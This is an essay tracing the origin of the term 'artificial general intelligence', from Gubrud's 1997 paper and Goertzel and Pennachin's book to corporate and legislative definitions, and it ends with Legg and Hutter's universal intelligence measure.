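# Artificial general intelligence: where the label came from and why it works as a horizon, not a measured status

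## Where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presents AGI as the ultimate goal of its field, and governments refer to it in official strategies, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* But *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an explainer that IBM last updated in July 2026, reports that academics have no consensus on what would qualify. Investors and officials are therefore relying on a label with no agreed test, and it is unclear how useful it can be to them.

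A goal can serve as a horizon, directing effort and attracting support even though nobody has said what would count as reaching it. Donors have long given money towards "a cure for cancer", for example, without first settling how many of the diseases called cancer it would have to cover. A measurable status is a condition that an agreed test can show a system to meet or fail on a given date, as a breath test shows whether a driver is over the legal limit. A trigger is a condition in a contract, pledge or law that changes someone's rights or duties when it is met, so a driver who is over the limit loses their licence. Drink-driving law runs fairly smoothly because its trigger rests on a measurable status. If the statute referred only to drivers who were "really drunk", the outcome would depend on who got to decide.

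AGI began as a name for a distant goal, and for years nobody needed it to be a status that could be measured. Problems arise when people write it into documents as a condition that triggers some action. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and one of the first researchers to work under the AGI name, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the current definitions is "simply impossible".

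### Older names for the ambition

The ambition behind artificial general intelligence is more than forty years older than the term. In 1955 John McCarthy and his co-authors proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence". They wrote that they would proceed on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They did not need the word "general" because they already meant all of intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that some participants at the 1956 workshop wanted to call the work "complex information processing" instead.

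In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, claimed that machines that could think, learn and create already existed. They predicted that within "a visible future" the range of problems these machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) treats this prediction as an early definition of general intelligence, and it comes close to what many people now mean by AGI. But it doesn't specify how well the machines must do on each problem, or give a date.

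The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. He argued against the claim with a thought experiment about a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any Chinese. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, later used "strong AI" much more loosely, for roughly what people now call AGI. The older name "human-level AI" stayed in use after "AGI" appeared. In 2006, around the field's fiftieth anniversary, AAAI, the American scholarly society for AI, published a magazine issue with one article on a route to "human-level intelligence" and another on a step toward "human-level AI".

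These names refer to slightly different things. Simon and Newell were talking about the range of problems a machine can handle. Searle was asking whether a machine that performs well has a mind, which no list of solved problems could settle. "Human-level" adds a human comparator, the people a machine is measured against, but doesn't specify whether they are average adults or experts. All of these differences come back in later disputes about AGI, so the term did not create them.

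### Why a minority wanted its own name

Researchers found broad intelligence very hard to achieve and small problems rewarding to work on. One early attempt at breadth, the General Problem Solver, took a goal such as finishing a puzzle and split it into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle them. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it did not learn. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that made the term known, Pennachin and Goertzel judged that the program's rigidity limited the kinds of problem it could solve. According to Roitblat, most researchers had turned to specific problems by the end of the 1960s, and later to those with economic value, such as detecting cancer in radiological images.

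Chess shows why success of this kind left some people dissatisfied. As late as 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would take general intelligence. Programmers instead reduced the game to a search through a tree of moves and countermoves, a far simpler job than whatever a human player does, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had passed what had looked like a test of general intelligence, but it could do nothing except play chess. A system like this, built for one task or a small family of tasks, is called narrow AI.

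The few large projects that kept the broader aim did not help its standing. In the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat began Cyc, in which trained staff tried to encode all of human common sense as logical formulas. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the result was useful but a long way from a mind. Japan's Fifth Generation project had tried to put all the pieces together and failed, in their view because it had no underlying theory of mind. They complained that other researchers had wrongly concluded from this failure that one should not try. Work on general intelligence, they wrote, had picked up "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were like building a perpetual motion machine.

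Pennachin and Goertzel also had a technical reason for wanting a separate field. They only partly accepted most researchers' assumption that solutions to narrow subproblems would eventually add up to general intelligence. They argued that the best way to build one faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of an integrated system, so excellent parts may not fit together.

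Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to return the field to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, was doing AI research at the time and remembers "AGI" as a pejorative that divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She says some of the supposedly frivolous work, including work on games, later helped advance machine intelligence. DeepMind's *The road to AGI*, a podcast episode about how to build general intelligence, gives that last point some support. It spends much of its time on MuZero, a program that mastered board games from chess to Go and that DeepMind then applied to practical problems. Critics of narrow AI were right about Deep Blue, but at best half right about where general methods would come from.

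### The first coinage: an arms-control paper

The first known use of the phrase comes from outside this quarrel, in Mark Gubrud's (1997) paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud worked in the physics department of the University of Maryland and prepared the paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted to molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of products atom by atom. According to a later post on the institute's site, *Nanotech and AI*, people had discussed how nanotechnology and AI might interact ever since the institute's first conference.

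Gubrud's main worry was a factory that can copy itself. If a country's production machinery doubles with every generation, and a generation might last as little as fifteen minutes, a rival who starts one generation late has half the weapons. Each side would feel pressure to begin first, and perhaps to strike first. He then argued that AI could produce much the same danger without nanotechnology. He thought people limit industry and armies more than materials do. Workers get tired and go home, engineers make mistakes, and soldiers resist being herded into senseless wars. A general substitute for the human brain would remove that limit, and the resulting war machine would obey orders without delay or resistance.

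He needed a name for the substitute, so he defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The systems also had to be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and to be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

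Complexity and speed are properties of the machinery. A machine could match the brain in both and be useless, or be far less complex and still run the mine. The condition about general knowledge excludes Deep Blue and similar systems, but doesn't specify how much knowledge is required. The condition about use is the most important. Gubrud himself said that what matters is whether the systems can replace human brains in such tasks. They therefore need not resemble a brain, be conscious or have any other competence irrelevant to the job, so Searle's question doesn't affect whether they qualify.

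Usefulness in place of people is also the only one of the three conditions that an observer could check directly, but it is still not a measurable status. "Essentially any" allows exceptions, and Gubrud did not say how many. Nor did he say how well the machine must do the work, although his examples suggest a comparison with the trained people who hold such jobs, such as a pilot or a staff officer, rather than with an average adult.

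The first person known to have defined AGI also doubted that machines would stay at the human level long enough for anyone to identify it. He thought a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably already exceed human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to calculators and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling for each copy. He considered it more realistic that AI systems would be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

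Although his arms-control paper defined AGI, none of the remedies he proposed waits for AGI to arrive. He called for a treaty against weapons in orbit, continued nuclear disarmament, the opening of states' territory to monitoring, and eventually an integrated system of international security. He based arms control on activity people could observe, and thought inspectors could verify that a country was not producing huge masses of arms or preparing the facilities to do so. He wanted these controls in place before any confrontation developed.

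The phrase had no following. Gubrud did not promote it or use it consistently, and his paper also uses "advanced artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI". His conference abstract includes the phrase without explaining it. Readers could probably understand it from the words themselves, which may be why someone else so easily invented it again.

### The second coinage: a title for a book

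Around 2002, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and Cassio Pennachin, his colleague in several software companies, were editing a collection of papers on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this was too controversial. The title implied that other people's AI wasn't real. He emailed friends for better ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he came to think it was better than the alternatives.

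The group considered several other names, including "broad AI" and "wide AI". Pei Wang preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. "Strong AI" was the obvious candidate because Kurzweil was already using it for nearly the same thing, but Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting it. First, it implied that other people's systems were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting, particularly when one of them was Deep Blue. (Kurzweil avoided this by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", which Goertzel and Pennachin found unsatisfactory.) Second, philosophers already used the phrase, so anyone who announced a strong AI project would have to explain whether they were claiming to build a mind or only something that performs like one.

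Goertzel supports the new name by citing its plain link to "AI" and its echo of the "g factor". Psychologists infer the g factor from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Wang mentions the same inspiration in Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field. However, Pennachin and Goertzel themselves noted that the g factor is controversial, and that many psychologists doubt whether any IQ test measures intelligence in a general way.

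Goertzel has doubts about every word of the name. "Artificial" suggests an artifice, or tool, and he did not think of the systems only as tools. He says "intelligence" has no clear meaning outside abstract mathematics, and points to a paper in which Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also worked on a formal measure of intelligence, collected more than seventy definitions of it. His deepest objection is to "general". He writes that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others, although one system can be more general than another. If that is right, someone has to choose how general a machine must be to count as an AGI, because the name doesn't specify it.

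The participants disagree slightly about who coined the term. DeepMind introduces Legg as the man who did. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur whose own design appears in the book, told an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg decided on it together. Goertzel credits Legg in his written account but has said elsewhere that it could have been Voss. The evidence seems to favor Legg, but only for the second coinage, since Gubrud's paper was in print years earlier. The versions agree that a few acquaintances chose the name by discussion to solve a problem with a title, and none of them describes trying to set a criterion.

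Sources disagree about when Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* was published. Goertzel and his website give 2005, while others cite 2007. Springer's record shows that the hardcover came out on 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition on 17 January 2007, with a copyright date of 2007. The contributors had written most of the material in 2002 and 2003, so the name was several years old by the time readers could buy the book.

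In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) write that this body of work had no name before and that "in this book we christen it". They had not heard of Gubrud, who had already used the phrase for a kind of machine. They were naming a kind of research, distinguished by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Their epigraph is a lament by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". A person can spend a whole career working on AGI in this sense without anyone knowing what a finished AGI would look like.

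The opening chapter does say something about the machine. Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud had expressly ruled out any such requirement. Later in the chapter they give a more sober list of abilities:

- solving problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense in which a human can
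- most probably, special efficiency in some domains and contexts
- using the general and the specialised abilities together
- learning from the environment, from teachers and from other intelligent systems
- getting better at new types of problem with experience

No item on the list has a threshold. The authors conceded that the list might be based too closely on human beings, and that human intelligence is "not all that general", because evolution fitted it to tasks such as vision and social life. They considered Alan Turing's test, in which a program must pass for a person in a typed conversation, sufficient but not necessary for AGI. Near the end of their survey, they wrote hopefully of their own system's chance of reaching "the AGI finish line", without saying where that line was.

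### A small field with a name

The label now had a community using it. Goertzel and his colleagues had set up the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), which held a first workshop on 20 and 21 May 2006, before the book came out. dblp's *AGI 2006* lists the location as Washington, DC, while *Seminal singularity and AGI events* (2006), a blog report from that month, gives North Bethesda, a Maryland suburb of the capital. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) reported the organisers' announcement that AI was ready to move from specialised problem-solving to "human level intelligence" and AGI. The speakers included Wang, Sam Adams of IBM, and Nick Cassimatis, who had also written one of that year's magazine articles on "human-level intelligence" and so, at least, was comfortable with both the old name and the new one.

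The blogger worried that people at the workshop, and at a meeting on the technological singularity a week earlier, were thinking in isolation, without a common vocabulary, and that theorists seemed reluctant to act. The blogger wrote that the vocabulary problem was worse on the singularity side, but that the AGI researchers had it too. When Goertzel and Wang published the workshop's proceedings in 2007, the first paper after their introduction was Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions of intelligence.

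A regular conference followed. The first, AGI-08, met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, in cooperation with AAAI, which suggests that the subject was gaining some acceptance. Its organisers described AGI research as the pursuit of AI's "original and ultimate goal". The second met in Arlington, Virginia, a year later and drew 67 submissions, many more than the first, according to the *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2009). The conferences were still modest, and the website that carried AGI-09's *Call For Papers* offered sponsorships from $1,000 to $10,000.

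Gubrud met the people who had reinvented his phrase at the second AGI conference. Goertzel, who had learned of the 1997 paper by then, dates the meeting to "the Second AGI Conference in 2010", but both of the conference's own records put that event on 6 to 9 March 2009. He probably has the year wrong rather than the conference, because he tells the story as an example of neighbours around Washington who work on the same things and never meet, and the second conference was held nearby in Arlington.

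In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a paper in the 2009 proceedings, Waser (2009) observed that AGI had "no consensus definition" but that everyone expected to recognise it on sight. He thought this expectation was unfounded. Researchers' examples ranged from exact simulations of a human brain to systems of infinite capability, and some researchers had even disputed whether particular human beings were generally intelligent. If people cannot agree about the examples, they cannot use recognition on sight as a test.

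The researchers also founded an AGI Society, which publishes the field's journal. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a long survey published there, Goertzel (2014) came to a slightly different view from Waser's. He thought that tests for fully achieving human-level AGI might be fairly straightforward, and suggested the Turing test or a robot that can graduate from elementary school or university. He considered measuring partial progress "controversial and problematic". This is a comfortable position for a field whose goal is far away. A robot with a degree would have convinced many sceptics in 2014, but no robot was close to earning one. Researchers had some arguments about method because they lacked an agreed scale between the systems of the day and that robot, but no one's rights or money yet depended on where a system fell between the two.

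## How the meaning changed as companies and governments took it up

### The researchers' banner

In the 2000s, researchers who felt out of place in their own field gathered under the label AGI. Goertzel recalls that people "thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). These researchers wanted a machine that could learn and carry what it learned from one task to another. Goertzel's 2014 survey still described an AGI system this way, as having "a general scope" and being "good at generalization across various goals and contexts". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes this wording in a list of definitions that goes back to 1976.

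Neither Goertzel's wording nor Legg and Hutter's formal measure uses humans as a benchmark. Legg and Hutter's measure rates an agent by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Pei Wang defined intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, as Bennett (2025) recounts in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*. Under Wang's definition, a machine that looked up every answer in an endless table would presumably not count as intelligent, however well it scored.

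Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, had the same ambition but a different test for success. He wrote in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". He argued that engineers should build "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special-purpose system for each job. He called the goal "human-level artificial intelligence" rather than AGI. OpenAI later chose almost the same test for AGI but left out the idea that people would teach the systems their jobs.

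### From a field to a company's mission

In 2010 Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Their stated aim was to "solve intelligence". Legg brought the researchers' meaning with him, so the definition hardly changed at first, but the audience now included investors. A research community can continue with a few dozen papers a year, whereas a company needs investors who will pay salaries for years before there is anything to sell. A very large goal with no date attached is well suited to attracting them. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

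OpenAI changed the definition in its Charter of April 2018, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and made it the company's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The definition no longer mentions learning or transfer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that, unlike many other definitions, it does not explicitly emphasise generality either. "Most" work implies some breadth, but because "systems" is plural, a company could in principle meet the definition with ten thousand narrow programs, one per job. Nilsson did not want this, and Goertzel's group had founded a field to avoid it.

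The economic wording probably suited OpenAI's public promise that everyone would share in the benefits of AGI, since work that people already pay for is an obvious source of benefits. A legislator or a donor can also see why such work matters without first learning what "generalization" means. OpenAI added that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve the outcome. A mission that can be fulfilled needs a finishing condition, so AGI was starting to resemble a measurable status rather than a horizon.

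### What the economic wording adds and leaves open

The Charter's definition at least relates to existing data, since statistical offices count jobs and wages, while nobody counts goals and contexts. It also requires autonomy, which excludes a tool that only helps a lawyer write faster. The first difficulty with the definition is the word "most".

In a hypothetical country of 100 workers, sixty clean, cook or look after people and earn $20,000 a year each, while the other forty work at desks and earn $60,000 each. A company builds a system that outperforms all forty desk workers but cannot do physical work. The desk workers hold 40 per cent of the jobs but earn two-thirds of the wages ($2.4 million out of $3.6 million). The system is therefore AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs. Neither measure includes parents who look after their own children, although a nanny would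 be paid for the same work.

The result also depends on whether physical labour counts. If it doesn't, the system has already mastered all the work that does, and nobody needs to choose whether to measure work by jobs or by wages. OpenAI's definition doesn't settle this. Gubrud's did, since he wanted systems that could run a mine, and Nilsson's "thousands of jobs" must include plenty of manual ones. In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak went furthest toward requiring physical work. His test, which our desk system would fail, requires a machine to enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee.

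Whether a system qualifies also depends on when the work is valued. Suppose the system is so cheap that the price of desk work falls by nine-tenths, while the amount of it stays the same. Desk work is now worth $240,000 a year and the cleaning, cooking and caring $1.2 million, so desk work makes up one-sixth of the total. The system is no worse at anything, but because it lowered the price of desk work, it no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work, even if "most" refers to money. Economists could avoid this by fixing prices and occupations at a base year, as they do when they measure growth, but somebody would have to choose the year, and the choice would affect the result, since a list of jobs from 1900 would consist largely of farm work.

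AI also changes the jobs themselves. A radiologist who spends her day checking a program's readings is doing work that hardly existed when OpenAI wrote the Charter. A tester could compare a new system with the radiologist alone, or with the radiologist and her software. In the second case, the standard rises with every improvement in AI. And if testers update the list of jobs as the labour market changes, it will tend to fill with work that machines still do badly, because people will have moved into those jobs.

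OpenAI has not kept to this wording. By April 2024, *Our vision for the future of AGI* on its website defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This version mentions neither work nor autonomy, so a highly intelligent system that only responds to questions could qualify. Readers had made the same substitution from the start. When the Charter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the economic definition and then explained that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. According to later press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on a test based on $100 billion in profits.

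### How AGI merged with superintelligence

Philosophers had distinguished human-level AI from superintelligence. In 2010 David Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In 2014 Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

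In ordinary use, people did not keep these levels separate. Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar wrote in 2023 that an AI becomes AGI once it beats "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill people have. On Chalmers's scale that is AI+, one level above the average human. Suleyman's co-founder Legg had used the term quite differently, since his measure doesn't compare the machine with people. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, goes further and treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms. Its shared definition of the two is nearly word for word what Bostrom wrote about superintelligence alone.

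Some people who used the term early, or who work on the subject professionally, find this frustrating. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean artificial superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Goertzel said that he and the other pioneers always expected machines to pass the human level, because "the human level is an arbitrary point". Musser distinguishes generality from level of intelligence. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

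People have a defensible reason for conflating AGI with superintelligence, though. Machines have uneven abilities, exceeding experts at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy. Suppose a system beats every specialist in nine fields and is hopeless in a tenth. If AGI requires human-level ability in all ten, the system qualifies once it becomes competent in the tenth, and by then it is far better than people in the rest. Gubrud suspected something similar in 1997 when he wrote about machines "bypassing human equivalence". The more breadth a definition requires, the closer AGI gets to superintelligence in practice, although a general machine with modest abilities remains possible. Equating AGI with superintelligence also makes promises more impressive and warnings more alarming, which probably helped that reading spread.

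Politicians have since merged the terms too, by lowering the bar for superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. (A separate clause covers systems able to disempower humanity.) Most researchers would use "AGI" for a system that only matches people across a broad range. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a system that "exceeds" human ability, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* used "surpasses". The choice of verb in the law would matter a great deal to a developer whose system had only equaled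 human performance.

### The substitutes

Companies have sometimes avoided the term AGI. Days after OpenAI published its Charter, its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, told Congress that the organisation's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity (Clark, 2018). The Charter makes the same promise but uses the term AGI.

Clark later co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred the term "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei thought "AGI" was imprecise and had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on a task by itself for days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This description specifies a human comparator and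 how the system would do physical work, both of which OpenAI had left vague. Amodei's purpose also differed from OpenAI's, since he wanted to explain what such a system might do for medicine and poor countries and needed a fairly specific picture to do so. Somebody would still have to judge what "smarter" means and which fields are relevant.

In 2025 several companies began using a more ambitious term, superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Meta reorganised its AI work that summer as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft followed in November with a superintelligence team under Suleyman, whose 2023 definition of AGI was already close to superintelligence. The companies set this goal beyond AGI although nobody had established where AGI begins,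 and there was no agreement that anyone had reached it. The new, larger goal probably helped them recruit researchers and justify enormous spending.

Altman rewrote OpenAI's principles in 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the new version put less weight on AGI than the Charter had. But OpenAI kept using the term. Its *Our principles* still mentions working with "other AGI efforts", and when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, it again suggested that AGI might have arrived.

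President Trump set out to replace a different term, "artificial intelligence" itself. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported the plan on 22 September 2026. A week later, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" the same day.

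The order's stated reason is that current systems "far exceed" what people envisioned when the field got its name. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, attributes the order to AI's growing unpopularity. It cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump told reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

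For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Business Today, that means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. A spam filter and Deep Blue both seem to meet this definition, so in federal documents the name for AI far beyond the best humans now also covers the narrowest programs in use. The order does not mention AGI, but an official who wants to distinguish AGI from the level above it has lost the usual word for that level. Meanwhile, Sanders and Casar's bill, which Sanders had introduced in the Senate six days earlier, would make "artificial superintelligence" a crime.

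This may be temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the technology's advanced capabilities. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, stresses that the order changes no statute and that only Congress could adopt a new definition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has nevertheless announced that it is changing its wording.

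### Was the meaning stable until companies weakened it?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that this understanding "remained broadly stable for many years". They say people later weakened the term by redefining it in terms of economic output or benchmark scores, often as commercial incentives grew.

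Some researchers kept the older idea. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of reasoning puzzles for machines, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems it wasn't designed or trained for. Bennett takes this to mean that the system must do so at least as well as a person. Bennett finds definitions based on human-level performance intuitive but hard to quantify, and prefers to define AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. The table lists these two definitions with six others. In it, Nilsson defines human-level AI, and Sanders and Casar define artificial superintelligence, rather than AGI.

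| Definition | Human comparator | Breadth | Performance or learning | Cognitive or economic | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Both | Economic and military | Included |
| Nilsson, 2005 | People in paid jobs | Most paid tasks | Both | Economic | Included by implication |
| Goertzel, 2014 | None | Various goals and contexts | Learning | Cognitive | Not stated |
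| OpenAI, 2018 | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Performance | Economic | Not stated |
| Chollet, 2019 | A person, as a learner | Problems new to the system | Learning | Cognitive | Not stated |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023 | The smartest humans | All human cognitive skills | Performance | Cognitive | Excluded by implication |
| Bennett, 2025 | A human scientist | As general as a scientist's adaptability | Learning | Cognitive | Included where experiments need them |
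| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Humans, unspecified | A broad range of domains or tasks | Performance | Cognitive | Not stated |

Every row asks for some kind of breadth, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that this much of the meaning has stayed stable. The rest of their history fits the table badly. The earliest definition is about usefulness in industry and war, and Nilsson measured success by paid work thirteen years before OpenAI did. Neither man was writing for an AI company. The human standard of comparison was never stable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on two similar sources, Goertzel's survey and Legg and Hutter's measure, but Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence, not AGI, and both sources come from the same small circle. Waser, who belonged to that circle, had already found no consensus in 2009.

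Those who say the definition was weakened have a better case about learning. Gubrud and Nilsson combined usefulness with an ability to learn, and OpenAI kept only the usefulness. This was a loss, because a system that can learn an unfamiliar job is more useful than one trained only for existing jobs. But OpenAI's definition also raised the level of performance required. A machine with the general learning ability of a bright child might well satisfy Goertzel's 2014 wording without coming close to outperforming people at most valuable work. Suleyman, a company founder, set a higher level of performance than anyone else in the table.

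Marcus himself has found it hard to avoid using a list of tasks. In 2022 he defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond a human's. He proposed to recognise it when a single system could succeed at three or more of five tasks, including Wozniak's coffee test. He and his co-authors now write that the original meaning emphasised flexibility "rather than success on fixed or curated task batteries". His five tasks are a small battery too. They are probably harder to game than most benchmarks, since a robot can't be trained in advance in a kitchen it has never seen, but Marcus still had to choose the tasks and set the pass mark at three.

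## The view that AGI can be defined and measured

Some researchers agree that "AGI" is a vague term but think they can make it precise by stipulating a definition, as physicists did with "temperature". People could tell hot from cold by touch, though unreliably, long before anyone could measure the difference. Early thermometer makers chose events that seemed to happen at the same heat every time, such as ice melting and water boiling. They marked the height of the mercury at each and divided the distance between the marks into equal steps. They did not have to prove that these steps captured the meaning of "hot". In the mid-nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the laws of thermodynamics to define a scale that does not depend on mercury or any other substance.

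A score for machines could show which system is ahead, how fast the field is moving and what current systems lack, even if nobody had settled which score amounts to AGI. Similarly, a nurse can see that a patient's temperature has risen by two degrees since the morning without an agreed definition of a fever. This is probably the best argument for trying to measure AGI, since it holds even if no threshold is ever found.

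Most of the older tests, such as Turing's conversation test and Wozniak's coffee test, can only be passed or failed. Nilsson's employment test is closer to a scale, because he proposed reporting the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects complaints about Turing's test. To pass, a machine must fake typing errors and hide its skill at arithmetic. The result also depends on the judges. In one case they failed a human because, as one judge explained, nobody could know that much about Shakespeare. A developer whose program is far from passing also learns little from its failure.

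### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as success at achieving goals in many environments, based on what experts' definitions had in common. They then expressed each part of their definition mathematically.

In their framework, an agent, written π, is anything that chooses actions, and an environment, written μ, is anything that responds to them, such as a maze or a game of chess. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work out what to do from the rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Always guessing "one" is best if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice if they are biased and change the guess.

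The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and the sum runs over all of them. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

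The weights must be unequal, because equal weights across infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already reward people for applying it. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

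To see how the weights work, suppose that a guessing game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10 (real programs would be far longer), so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A simple learning program that earns 0.8 of the reward in the guessing game and nothing at chess scores 0.1. Deep Blue, which earns the full reward at chess and nothing in the guessing game, scores about 0.001. By this measure, the simple program is about a hundred times as intelligent as Deep Blue. Deep Blue's low score roughly matches what the founders of the AGI field thought about narrow AI.

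Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those never stop running, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one that no program can compress, but nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so in practice people run a collection of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could build a regular sequence that met it. For intelligence, a tester could sample environments and replace complexity with a computable substitute that also counts a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a prototype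 test that samples environments.

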